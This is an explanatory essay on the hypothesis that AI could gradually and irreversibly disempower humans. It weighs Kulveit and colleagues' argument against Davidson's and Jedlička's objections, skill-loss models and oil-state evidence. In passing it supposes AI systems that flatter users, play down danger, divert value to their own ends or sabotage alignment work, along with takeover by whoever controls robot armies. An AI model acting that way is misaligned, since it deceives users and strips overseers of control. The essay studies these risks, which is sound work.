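# Why gradual human disempowerment by AI may be hard to reverse

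## The argument: how the means of regaining influence could disappear

Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesized process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and government because AI systems take over, one role at a time, the work those institutions now need people to do. Most research on catastrophic risk from AI concerns two other possibilities: people who deliberately misuse AI, for instance to make a biological weapon, and a misaligned AI (one that does not do what its developers or users want) that abruptly tries to take control. Gradual disempowerment requires neither, and could happen even if every replacement were legal and profitable and every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

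Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the best-known statement of the idea in *Position*, a paper they first posted in January 2025 and shortened for that July's ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They predict a loss of influence and argue that it could become "effectively irreversible". The second claim is harder to establish because groups that lose power sometimes get it back. Supporting it requires explaining why the usual ways of regaining power would stop working.

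Parts of the argument predate the paper. In a 2019 essay, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described people slowly losing control of a world that machines optimize toward whatever is easy to measure. Garfinkel (2021) argued in *Is democracy a fad?* that automation could undo the economic conditions that let democracy spread. In 2024, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished sudden AI catastrophes from ones that accumulate through many smaller harms. Eisenpress (2024) used almost the same name for the idea in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, the year before the paper appeared.

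### From replacement to permanent loss

The six claims of Kulveit and colleagues form a chain that runs roughly like this:

1. The economy, culture and the state serve people tolerably well today, partly because people steer them on purpose and partly because they run on human labor and thought.
2. AI will replace people in more and more of the roles that keep these systems running.
3. As it does, people's deliberate steering weakens, and so does the pull toward human interests that came from needing people.
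4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that people dislike, AI will pursue those rewards more efficiently than people did.
5. Loss of influence in one system speeds the loss in the others.
6. The combined loss could become effectively permanent, which the authors count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody sets out to cause it.

One could accept everything up to the last claim and still expect people to recover their influence later.

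Explicit alignment, in the paper's terms, means keeping a system in line with what people want through deliberate acts such as voting or boycotting. Implicit alignment is the tendency of a system to serve people because it needs them. For example, customers who switch to a coffee roaster that pays its growers better are steering the coffee trade explicitly. But the trade also needs pickers, drivers and baristas, who must eat, stay healthy enough to work and be willing to turn up, and who spend their wages on things they like. Because it needs these workers, the trade helps support them without anyone having to vote for it. The owners of a fully automated coffee company could still sell to anyone with money, but they would have no business reason to care whether the people living near the plantation were healthy or could read.

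The argument about reversal depends heavily on implicit alignment, which gets less attention in everyday politics. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, said in an interview published in January 2026 by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argues that Western governments have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth.

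Disempowerment also comes in degrees. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps much richer than now, while their share of influence falls. In absolute disempowerment, they lose so much influence that they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he expects a comfortable and possibly long period first, with cheap goods and better services. He expects the frightening phase to come after the machine economy has doubled enough times that land or energy grows scarce and people must compete with machines for it. He thinks ordinary mechanisms could cause this. Property taxes, for example, already push older people out of houses that bigger families could use.

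If he is right about that order, reversal is harder, because people have little reason to fight for influence while life is good, and by the time they have a reason they may have lost the means to do so.

### Hard to resist is different from hard to reverse

Much of the discussion of gradual disempowerment is about why people would not resist it. The proposed answer is competition. Once machines operate more safely than surgeons do, a hospital that insists on human surgeons looks reckless. A company that keeps its staff loses customers to one that doesn't, and a country that restrains its companies falls behind its rivals. In interview highlights published by the host, Wiblin, Duvenaud imagines voters electing one "pro-human" politician after another and finding each time that the winner has no workable policy for slowing automation. He expects competitive pressure to force whichever party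 wins to let automation continue, and is not much worried about one particular party taking power and keeping it.

None of this makes the loss of influence permanent. Suppose competition pushes every country into automating, and ten years later most people find the result intolerable. If they can still shut down the economy by refusing to work, vote a government out, and count on soldiers to refuse certain orders, they can renegotiate. The loss is hard to reverse only if they have lost these powers too. Competition would also discourage a reversal, since a country that tried to bring people back into its factories and ministries would face the same disadvantage as one that had never let them go.

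In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and realistic mechanisms for restoring it. They note that people could survive and prosper in that condition. The definition needs the second part because people who delegate decisions to AI keep their power as long as they can overrule the system, replace it or change the arrangement. The mechanisms must also be realistic. A legal right to switch off an automated power grid is of little use if doing so would also cut power to hospitals.

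### The levers, one at a time

Here, a lever is any means by which people make institutions respond to them. Each lever could disappear if AI took away what gives it force.

A strike works because an employer needs the strikers' labor soon and cannot get it elsewhere. Garfinkel's *Is democracy a fad?* gives the blunt version: if human labor loses nearly all its value, striking becomes "totally obsolete" as a way of applying pressure. Some arithmetic shows how the decline could go before that point. The numbers are an illustration and not a forecast. Assume that pay reflects what workers add to output, so that the labor share (the part of national income that people receive as pay for work) measures how much of output depends on them. Then

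*output lost ≈ fraction of the workforce on strike × labor share.*

If half the workforce goes on strike when the labor share is 60%, output falls by about 30%, a loss no government could wait out. At a labor share of 5%, the same strike reduces output by about 2.5%, similar to the loss in a bad year. These estimates multiply the labor share by the fraction of workers on strike, which assumes that each striker's absence reduces output by the same amount. In the standard textbook model of production (Cobb–Douglas, where output is proportional to *K*^(1−*s*) × *L*^*s* for capital *K*, labor *L* and labor share *s*), each additional striker reduces output by more than the last, and the losses are about 34% and 3.4%. With either method, the loss is roughly ten times larger at the higher labor share.

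But a few workers doing a task that nobody has automated yet can have far more leverage than their pay suggests. A wage tracks what one more worker would add, which may be much less than what the whole group contributes. Suppose AI runs a country's ports except for one inspection that only a few thousand licensed people can do. Their wages would be a tiny share of national income, but if they went on strike, the ports would stop until someone trained replacements or automated the inspection. Whether this leverage helps anyone else depends on what they strike for, and each strike increases the incentive to automate the task.

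Spending and boycotts give people influence only if they have money that sellers want, and most people's money now comes from wages. If wages dry up, people will be left with investment income and state payments, and if AI companies increasingly trade with one another, a consumer boycott will affect a shrinking share of their sales. People could still own the AI and collect the profits, and Duvenaud concedes to 80,000 Hours that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why they could not collect "some small rent forever". But he worries that ownership is fragile when the owners play no part in production. English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution held the land and the political connections, yet most of them missed out on the new industrial wealth. In August 2025, when Duvenaud gave the interview, ordinary savers had no direct way to invest in Anthropic or xAI. Without the ability to sell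 labor, a person who loses everything would also be unable to rebuild by going back to work, as people can today.

Elections need not stop for votes to lose their force. A vote has force when officials carry out the result and the government is able to do what voters asked. Competition limits what governments can do. On whether officials would carry out the result, Garfinkel draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who explain democracy by what elites stand to lose from accepting or refusing it. Industrialization gave elites less to lose from accepting democracy, because factories are harder to divide up than land and owners gained from an educated workforce. It also gave them more to lose from refusing, because of crowded cities, mass armies and supply chains that unrest could break. Widespread automation would reverse much of this. Ordinary people's schooling and freedom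 would no longer contribute to growth, and a population living on welfare payments would have strong reason to vote for radical redistribution. Garfinkel cautions that such theories are hard to confirm and leave many historical cases unexplained.

People have some influence over a government that depends on their taxes, even if they do nothing to exert it. A government funded by taxes on wages and household spending has to keep its population productive and reasonably cooperative, which gives it a reason to pay for schools and to leave people free to move, trade and change jobs. If most revenue came from a handful of AI companies, the government would need to keep those companies content. States that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent.

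AI could at first make protest and revolt more effective, because unemployed citizens have time and AI could help them organize. Duvenaud thinks this would provoke a crackdown. He says in Wiblin's highlights that governments can tolerate civil disobedience at its present level because most people have jobs and cannot block roads all day. If 30% or 40% of the population could, he expects the state either to restrict them or to collapse. The state would also have lost an old reason for restraint, which is that people who need permission for everything make poor workers. Garfinkel expects elites to fear revolt much less once machines can suppress crowds better than police can. I doubt that protest and revolt would be weaker at every stage, but the argument requires only that the state prevail in the end.

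Most of the other means of regaining influence depend on officials and soldiers being able to refuse orders. A stolen election, for example, succeeds only if clerks, judges and troops go along with it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud gives the example of a man who announces on the radio that he is the new president. Today people can call soldiers they know and find out that he isn't. The hard part of a coup is persuading many armed people, any of whom may refuse. Whoever had administrator access to an army of robots would not need to persuade anyone. Duvenaud adds that even the government might be unable to tell who was in charge without an open show of force. AI systems could in principle refuse unlawful orders too, but people would then depend on whoever trained and configured the systems, and on nobody having changed the settings since.

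Cultural pressure, finally, is the power to shame, praise and persuade, and it depends on people being the ones who make culture and pass it on. Duvenaud credits this part of the paper to his coauthor Jan Kulveit. Groups whose norms worked against their own survival tended to disappear. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he says rejected both violence and sex. This crude selection kept cultures roughly compatible with human life, but it would not apply to norms that AI systems develop while talking mostly to each other. Control over what people hear matters too, because whoever decides how a popular chatbot frames a dispute shapes the default answer for millions. Duvenaud imagines a society in which demands for human priority count as bigotry toward machines. People there might not want to regain influence even if they still had the means.

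### Why they might fail together

Most of the seven means of regaining influence depend on someone powerful needing ordinary people to work, pay, fight or obey. AI removes several of those needs at about the same time, so these means could fail together. If they failed independently, people could use the ones that still worked to restore the others.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that the systems also reinforce one another. Economic power shapes cultural narratives and political decisions, and cultural shifts affect how people vote and spend. A company that has automated its workforce has money for lobbying and no employees to object. More favorable rules let it automate more, and people come to use its products to read about whether those rules are fair.

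Attempts at repair can make matters worse when people fix one system by relying on another and then come to depend on the second. Universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, is the clearest example. It would replace lost wages and restore some consumer power, but it would also leave most households with a single source of income, controlled by the institution they most need to be able to defy. Recipients could not put pressure on the state by striking, as workers can with an employer. Duvenaud expects politics under such a scheme to become a contest over shares, with each group arguing that its way of life deserves more support than its neighbor's, though he grants in Wiblin's highlights that people could also campaign together for a larger total. How dangerous the dependence is would depend on the details, for instance whether people receive a payment that a minister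 can withhold or own assets that courts will protect, which would require that court rulings still be obeyed.

AI itself might give people a new way to regain influence. Duvenaud calls good advice from AI the biggest reason for hope, because people whose AI systems really served them could see trouble coming, choose better policies and organize. He has two doubts about this. People may see a disaster coming, such as a world war, and still be unable to coordinate to avoid it. Governments may also keep the fully loyal systems for themselves and give citizens versions that will not help with a really effective protest. He described the result to 80,000 Hours as a race. People coordinate badly now, while they have a lot of influence, and if they later become able to coordinate far better, they may have less influence to use.

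### How much the authors claim

Kulveit and colleagues infer irreversibility from how the means of influence work. They offer no formal model, and they don't give a threshold of lost influence past which recovery fails or estimate how quickly one means of influence could restore another. Their wording is suitably cautious, saying that the loss "could" become "effectively" irreversible. I think the inference is a good explanation of why recovery would get harder with time, but a much weaker case that it would eventually become impossible. Critics have challenged this step from harder to impossible.

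The authors think intervention is still possible. They propose measuring how much influence people have, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening the ways people steer institutions, and researching how to keep whole societies aligned with their members. They regard limits on AI's influence as mostly stopgaps, because whoever accepts a limit becomes less competitive, which is also why the process is hard to resist.

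Since then Duvenaud has spoken publicly the most of the six. In Wiblin's highlights, he puts the chance that almost everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%, counting all routes to disaster, including sudden ones. He thinks the most likely future is one in which gradual disempowerment weakens people's hold on the state until a coup or a misaligned AI takes what control they have left. He calls himself an amateur in the social sciences and asks historians and economists to do better. In December 2025 he discussed how property rights might erode, and why aligning AI with people might become unpopular, on the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*. Another coauthor, Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, has been working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. The idea has since reached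 a general audience. In October 2026 CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* reported researchers' view that the time to prepare is now, and quoted one who called gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem".

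## Objections and replies: could people take influence back?

The most detailed objections are in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (August 2025), rough notes that Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, wrote after a couple of days with the long version of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Kulveit and at least one coauthor replied in the comments. Davidson accepts much of the argument, including that cultures have so far had to keep people productive but may soon not have to, and that ordinary citizens could lose most of their power. But he doubts that everyone would lose power. He thinks the convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI or end in power concentration, where most people lose influence while a small group keeps it. He guesses that a world where AI is aligned and all humans still lose control is about ten times less likely than extreme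 power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

If power were concentrated in a human elite, most people would be disempowered. For reversal, this differs from all humans losing influence because the elite could in principle hand influence back, though it might not want to.

### Owning the machines

Davidson objects on economic grounds that wages are only one source of income. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, he expects competition to push their pay down, because copies of an AI are quick to make. Their numbers would grow until each earned barely enough to rent the computers it runs on, with nothing left to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. He grants that ownership of capital would be very unequal.

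One commenter replied that the wage argument would also prove that no corporation can grow, since competition should push every firm's costs up to its revenue. In practice, some firms earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and gain lasting advantages from their size. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't be exactly at the minimum, but he expects them to be close. The same commenter thought AI income would be about as hard to tax as corporate income, because an AI business could make its consumption, employment and investment hard to tell apart.

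An invented example shows how much turns on rates of return. Suppose people hold 95% of all wealth and earn 5% a year, while AI systems in effect control the other 5% and earn 8%. If both reinvest everything, the human share after *t* years is

*95 × 1.05^t ÷ (95 × 1.05^t + 5 × 1.08^t).*

If returns are unequal, people's share of wealth falls from 95% to about 82% after 50 years and 53% after 100. With equal returns, it stays at 95% indefinitely. Even in the unequal case, people's wealth grows about 130-fold by year 100, so their disempowerment is relative rather than absolute.

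Davidson in effect expects people to earn the same returns as AI systems, because they could have superhuman AI invest for them. A commenter answering on Kulveit's behalf objected that an AI adviser would not help ordinary savers overcome the legal barriers to investing in the leading AI companies. Another reader pointed out that the same rules restrict AI systems at least as much. This exchange supports Davidson's position, because such barriers would enrich well-connected humans at the expense of other humans, which is the outcome he predicts.

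Equal returns are not quite enough, though, because people have to spend some of theirs on living expenses. If both sides earn 8% and people spend three percentage points of that each year, their wealth grows at 5% and their share falls exactly as in the first case.

Kulveit's stronger reply is that people might not keep what they own. Property rights seem secure in Britain or the US, but they hold because a state enforces them, and a tax on AI needs the same state. Davidson asked why this would be a new problem, since property already depends entirely on the state. The answer was that people without wages cannot recover from losing it. Even a 1% annual chance of mass confiscation, again as an illustration, means about a 63% chance of at least one confiscation in a century. Davidson's objection shows that people could stay rich for a long time, but not how they would recover if they lost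 their wealth.

He sketches a way to make ownership more durable, under the heading "Especially rough thoughts". The state would tax AI, give everyone some money, require them to keep it invested, and let them spend only the interest. Incomes would continue without new redistribution every year. They would also be harder to take away than a basic income, because a government would have to seize shares that people already own.

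People would still depend on the state under this scheme, though. Officials would keep the register of owners, enforce the rule against selling and find capital for each new child. A government that can forbid people to sell their shares already has many of the administrative systems it would need to freeze those shares. Under the interest rule, people who spend all their interest never add to their capital, so if both sides in the example earned 8%, the human share would drop below half in about 38 years. Letting people spend only part of the interest would slow or stop the decline, but they would start with lower incomes.

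Owning wealth may also bring less influence than it seems to. Kulveit notes that an organization can collect income in someone's name while giving that person little say over how the money is used. Households could end up in that position if AI fund managers cast their shareholder votes.

### Culture, and the people in charge

Davidson thinks people who keep their money will also keep control of culture, because even if AI produces most of it, people will be the paying audience. He argues that those who fall for addictive or manipulative content will visibly do badly, and that others will copy the people who are flourishing.

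Kulveit answered that this treats preferences as fixed, as economists usually do, when culture largely determines what people want. He said, for example, that people with very little money in India and Pakistan run anonymous X accounts that influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems that make culture. The commenter writing for Kulveit pointed out that humans also own today's clickbait farms. Competition for attention still decides much of what those farms publish.

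A reader skeptical of the paper offered a better defense of Davidson's position. Suppose groups that favor human control fund only 1% of the AI systems making content. If content that is about as engaging as possible is cheap to make, the 1% could match the other 99% in quality, and an audience that preferred the pro-human message would choose it. This would matter a lot for recovery, because people would keep hearing the case for taking influence back. It works only if whoever runs the platforms allows that content to reach them.

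On government, Davidson doesn't see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power against their will. If alignment works, truthful AI advisers will tell them what is coming. These leaders are also few in number, deal with each other repeatedly, and could use AI to help them negotiate. He can't think of a concrete trade-off that would force them to give up control permanently.

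Kulveit disputes the idea that a few dozen people would be in control. He says the person nominally in charge of a large state or corporation is often closer to its servant, citing how much Britain does in the name of a king who decides little of it. He argues that if government AI served the state as an institution, officials would end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served a president personally, the country would be heading toward dictatorship, which he expects both the state and its citizens to fight. Davidson asked two questions that were not fully answered: why officials wouldn't notice that they were approving everything and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

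A coauthor gave other reasons why leaders might fail. They must divide the gains from cooperation, and there is no obviously correct way to do so. Some might also knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then takes over. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the rest, because those who plan for the long term must still stay competitive in the short term.

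Davidson has the stronger argument on whether every human would lose power, since a small group with that much at stake and good advice should often manage to protect itself. But that would not protect everyone else. Sienicki and Sienicki score human influence on a scale from 0 to 1 and acknowledge that the score does not show how influence is distributed. A world run by fifty people might score well. The rest of the population's chance of regaining influence would depend on whether the fifty had any reason to share it.

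### Does a slow process leave time?

Davidson thinks the gradual pace is a reason for optimism and even for putting off work on the problem. People may not notice a coup or a sudden AI takeover until it is too late, but they could watch gradual disempowerment develop, understand it better than anyone does now and use powerful AI to respond. If it went so far that everyone was suffering, they would all have an enormous incentive to fix it.

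But an incentive is useful only to people who can act on it, and the paper argues that people's means of acting weaken as they lose influence. A gradual process helps if people's understanding grows faster than their influence shrinks, but neither side has estimated either rate. The coauthor added that the process has already started, citing the AI arms race, and doesn't expect it to stop.

A related objection comes from Davidson, who thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power, and doubts that this condition would last. Developers could have millions of superintelligent systems work on alignment for years, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If these systems were reasonably well aligned, they would make their successors better aligned. Badly misaligned systems might sabotage the work, but the danger would then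 be an ordinary AI takeover rather than gradual disempowerment.

This dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit says the argument holds even if AI is aligned, as long as "aligned" means that an AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well. It would fail only under a far more demanding definition, such as AI that carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, similarly treats disempowerment as the default outcome in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), even if AI is aligned to its users and developers, because people would keep choosing to hand over power. He thinks humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. The coauthor suggested that researchers might also solve alignment but produce aligned systems that perform worse, so competition would keep companies from using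 them.

Davidson then tried to build the strongest version of the case he was criticizing, and found it more convincing than he expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies are split into several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. The AI is misaligned but doesn't seek power, and it gives its users a large competitive advantage. People adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, including successionism, the view that AI ought to inherit the future. Most come to prefer AI that plays down the danger, and they take warnings as attacks on their status. Eventually anyone who wants to compete must use systems that divert more than 99% of the value they create to their own ends.

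In this story the elite is too large and too divided to coordinate. Its members don't expect to die, so they have less at stake personally. Rival countries can't make binding agreements because each would have to let the other's AI inspect its own, and neither trusts the other's AI. Davidson also tried a version in which alignment is solved. Companies could then sell truthful AI, but they find that flattering AI sells better and deceive themselves about it.

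He concluded that the threat is coherent but still unlikely at that scale. One of his reasons is that cultures often change because older generations die, which might not happen in this future. A commenter replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, once they stop working and drift out of touch, and that the paper predicts the same for nearly everyone.

Reversal looks hardest in the strengthened version. People could still organize, at least for a while, but most no longer believe that anything has gone wrong.

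### Would people really go quietly?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds that kind of passivity implausible. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that Kulveit and colleagues' argument and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms both include only feedback that makes matters worse. He says they leave out feedback that slows a process down, as when layoffs provoke strikes that win limits on automation. He attributes this omission to their picture of society as a set of interacting systems, which leaves little room for people who organize and fight.

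Jedlička expects the spread of AI to create opposing camps. People whose jobs and investments depend on AI would defend it, and those who had lost work or independence because of it could form a resistance. He thinks the second group may organize better than displaced workers did in the past, because many of them will be highly skilled professionals. He also describes a "social singularity", a break in politics that happens because people expect transformative AI. This could redirect or stop the technology before it exists, so predicting disempowerment could help prevent it.

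Jedlička's precedents are less encouraging. The Luddites broke textile machinery in 1811–1812 and farm laborers in the Swing Riots destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, but he acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. He says Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to hold off a revolution but barely explore the conflict. He doesn't show that the rebels would win, however, and he allows that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, delay change for decades or fix a society's course permanently.

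His discussion of lock-in also gives the paper some support. Lock-in happens when a choice becomes hard to undo because people have invested money in it and formed habits and rules around it. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a fight over the width of railway tracks. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War sped the adoption of the same gauge in place of more than twenty others. Jedlička uses these cases to show that one political decision can shape a technology for generations, and he expects early choices about how to train and govern AI to have similarly lasting effects on later systems. Good early choices might lock in human influence, but a society that chose badly would have to overcome the same investments, habits and rules to change course.

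He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the US, the EU and China have different institutions and will adopt AI at different speeds. A country that kept people in important roles could preserve skills and serve as an example to others, if it could withstand the competition.

Jedlička makes a strong case that disempowerment would proceed less smoothly than the paper suggests and that people would have real chances to change direction. Most of those chances come early, while workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders. He says much less about a society that has already lost those powers, and he concedes that people could permanently lose control over AI even without open conflict.

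### If people forget how

Taking back a role also requires people who can do it. A government that wanted human tax inspectors again would be stuck if nobody remembered how to audit a company. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to put this problem into mathematics. Their learning equation is

*dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.*

Here *H* is human capability, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. The first term represents learning, at a speed set by α. Learning slows when people delegate more, because they practice less, and when they have little skill to build on. The small number ε, normally 0.01, lets people start learning again even if they have no skill left. The second term represents forgetting, at rate β. In a companion equation, delegation rises whenever AI is more capable than people, and social pressure adds to the effect.

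In simulations of 100 people, average human capability stays above 0.8 as long as AI capability is below 0.8 on the same scale, but falls to about 0.16 when AI capability reaches 0.9. The estimated tipping point is near 0.85, a level GPT-4 had reached by March 2023, based on the paper's average of four benchmarks. The paper describes this threshold as a hypothesis that follows from the model, not an established fact.

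The paper's supplement overstates how long recovery would take in its model. According to the supplement, people starting from zero, with all AI removed, would need about 2,000 time units to get back to half of full capability. Solving the equation with the same values (α = 0.05, ε = 0.01) gives about 92, and the paper's own sensitivity analysis reports 77.8. The larger figure equals 1/(αε), which ignores that learning speeds up as skill returns.

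Recovery isn't much slower than loss. If β is also 0.05, which is within the range the paper tests, total delegation takes about 92 time units to reduce capability from 1 to 0.01. If people then stopped delegating, capability would return to 0.5 after about 78 units and 0.9 after about 121. This differs greatly from the paper's statement that a decade of delegation would take centuries to undo.

Most of the remaining slowness comes from the assumption that learning depends on the skill people already have. Without the factor (*H* + ε), the climb from zero to one half takes about 14 time units instead of 92. If the factor is kept but ε is set to zero, people who have lost all their skill never recover. Manuals, retired experts and AI tutors could all raise ε, and at 0.25 the paper's recovery time falls to 28 units. The model was also fitted to mathematics scores from 15 countries, but internet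 use was spreading throughout the period, so the data provide no evidence of what happens when people give a technology up.

In the model, recovery is impossible under complete delegation because nobody practices. The simulated people also never choose to practice to stay independent, and they delegate more whenever AI is better. With AI at 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks themselves raises their capability from 0.16 to 0.31, and requiring 40% raises it to 0.53. Lost skill would therefore make a reversal slow and expensive, but the harder problem in the model is getting people to stop delegating. Kulveit and colleagues already use competition to explain why people keep delegating.

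### Should people want influence back?

Some critics question whether losing control would be bad. Davidson thinks it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. An aligned system might give people more of what they want than they could get by deciding for themselves. He objects to proposals that would keep people in charge even after strong evidence showed that the AI was trustworthy.

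In a comment on the forum post where Kulveit (2025) announced the paper, Matthew Barnett asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial ethical perspective. He wrote that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that few people now regret that the aristocracy did. One weakness of the comparison is that aristocrats lost power largely to other people, whose interests plainly count. Whether a transfer to AI would be as acceptable depends on whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, or on how well they would look after people's interests.

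If either view is right, a permanent loss of control need not be a catastrophe, and trying to reverse it could do harm. Still, people could hand over most decisions and keep the ability to take them back, which would protect them if they had misjudged the AI. Davidson asks for evidence that AI systems are trustworthy, but that evidence would come from systems that people could still correct, and it might not hold for the systems that succeed them.

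Keeping the ability to take influence back from AI can make it harder for rival states to secure peace. In Davidson's strengthened scenario, such states fail to make peace partly because a truly binding agreement would require them to hand full military power to AI, and they are wary of doing so. A handover that people could cancel at any time would not bind anyone, so the states would have to choose between a more secure peace and being able to reverse the handover.

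## What history shows about rulers who do not need their people

Kulveit and colleagues assume that institutions serve people largely because the institutions need them. Oil-rich states are the closest thing to a test of this assumption, because a government that sells enough oil can fund itself with little help from its citizens.

### Oil states

Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, gave an influential definition of a rentier state as one where most income is rent from abroad, only a few people produce it, and the government receives most of it. In the Arab oil states of the 1980s, oil supplied more than 90% of government revenue, but producing and distributing it took only 2–3% of the labor force. The rulers were often generous. Kuwait's government bought land from prominent families at prices that had little to do with the market. Citizens of the oil states got free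 or very cheap schooling and health care and could usually find a government job, but they had much less say in politics. Beblawi thought that people who pay virtually no tax are "far less demanding" about political participation. He drew on a distinction by his coeditor, Giacomo Luciani, between states that live off production at home and states that mainly hand out money from elsewhere.

Writers on AI use the term "intelligence curse" for the same idea, that a state living off AI, as others live off oil, would lose its reason to invest in its people. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that this could lead to concentrated power. The analogy with oil is inexact, because Beblawi insisted that the rent must come from abroad, since rent earned at home needs a productive economy to pay it. A country whose AI companies sell worldwide would fit that condition. If the companies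 sold mostly to households at home, the government would still need those households to have money, at least until the companies found other customers.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil has this effect. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy score from 0 to 10. He related each state's score to its fuel exports as a share of GDP five years earlier, controlling for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the state's earlier score. Each extra percentage point of GDP from fuel exports was associated with a score about 0.035 points lower. For a country whose fuel exports were about 45% of GDP, such as Kuwait or Nigeria, that comes to roughly 1.5 points. Food exports, which take far more workers to produce, were not associated with lower scores.

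Ross also tested possible reasons for the link between oil and autocracy. States that raised more of their revenue from personal and business taxes were more democratic, and when he added taxes to the regression, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Government spending accounted for about 7% of the effect and military spending for about 6%. Together, these would still leave most of it unexplained. The link with taxes also disappeared when he allowed two or three years for taxes to have an effect. So tax dependence, the explanation that applies most directly to AI, has weaker support than the overall link between oil and autocracy.

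Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that researchers who compare countries can attribute to oil the effects of other things oil states have in common. Saudi Arabia, for instance, might be undemocratic for reasons older than its oil industry. They collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with its own past, which removes the effect of any permanent difference between countries. They did not find that higher resource income made countries less democratic. Of 53 states that relied on oil or other minerals, only eight tended to be less democratic when their resource income was higher, while nineteen tended to be more democratic and the rest showed no clear pattern. Ross had already reported in a footnote that his oil result lost statistical significance when he used a similar method.

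In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and explained much of the disagreement. Oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, so comparing them only with their own past makes oil look harmless. But countries without much oil became far more democratic over the same years. Most of the data also come from a time when foreign companies kept the profits. After a wave of nationalizations and new contracts, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974, according to one estimate Andersen and Ross cite.

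Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often as the larger producers. Andersen and Ross also found a negative effect of oil on democracy after about 1980 when they controlled for permanent differences between countries, as Haber and Menaldo had done, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In one of their models, about $2,600 more oil income per person, a typical difference, lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the effect starts in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it starts in 1984. They estimate that oil explains only about 3% of the variation in oil producers' scores after 1984, and they concede that they can't prove nationalization caused the change.

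Andersen and Ross cite studies in which oil keeps autocracies from becoming democracies but has no effect, on average, on countries that are already democratic. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review of the field, Ross (2013) also found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. Norway and Britain found a lot of oil and stayed democratic. Oil money seems to make political influence harder to gain, but not usually to take it from people who already have it. If AI revenue worked the same way, a democracy might survive it, but one that lapsed would be harder to restore. Norway is an imperfect guide to an automated country, however, because Norwegians still do most of Norway's work and pay taxes on what they earn.

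### Taxing people in Kananga

The oil studies don't show whether taxing people makes them more demanding or whether demanding people live in countries with more taxes. A field experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo gives better evidence. In 2016 the government of Kasaï Central province began sending collectors door to door for the property tax in Kananga, a large city, and randomized the rollout across its 356 neighborhoods. In the comparison neighborhoods, owners were still supposed to pay at the tax ministry, but almost nobody did.

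Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, found that the campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. It also raised political participation by about 5 percentage points, or 31%. Weigel explained on a World Bank blog that the country had postponed its elections indefinitely, so he instead measured whether residents attended town hall meetings with officials or took an anonymous evaluation of the government to a drop box downtown. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and lost time. He measured the effect an average of about eight months after collection and saw no sign that it was fading.

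In the taxed neighborhoods, residents who had registered as taxpayers were more likely to participate, but those who paid the tax participated no more than those who didn't. Weigel thinks bargaining best explains this, since people who have not yet paid can still withhold payment. One resident complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?"

The experiment supports Beblawi's claim about citizens, but the argument about AI also concerns governments, and Weigel didn't measure whether officials gave people what they asked for. The experiment also studied a first tax, so it doesn't show what would happen if a government stopped taxing people who had voted all their lives. They might keep making demands out of habit. A government could start taxing people again to revive participation, but in a heavily automated economy most of them might have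 little to tax.

### Riots and the vote in 1832

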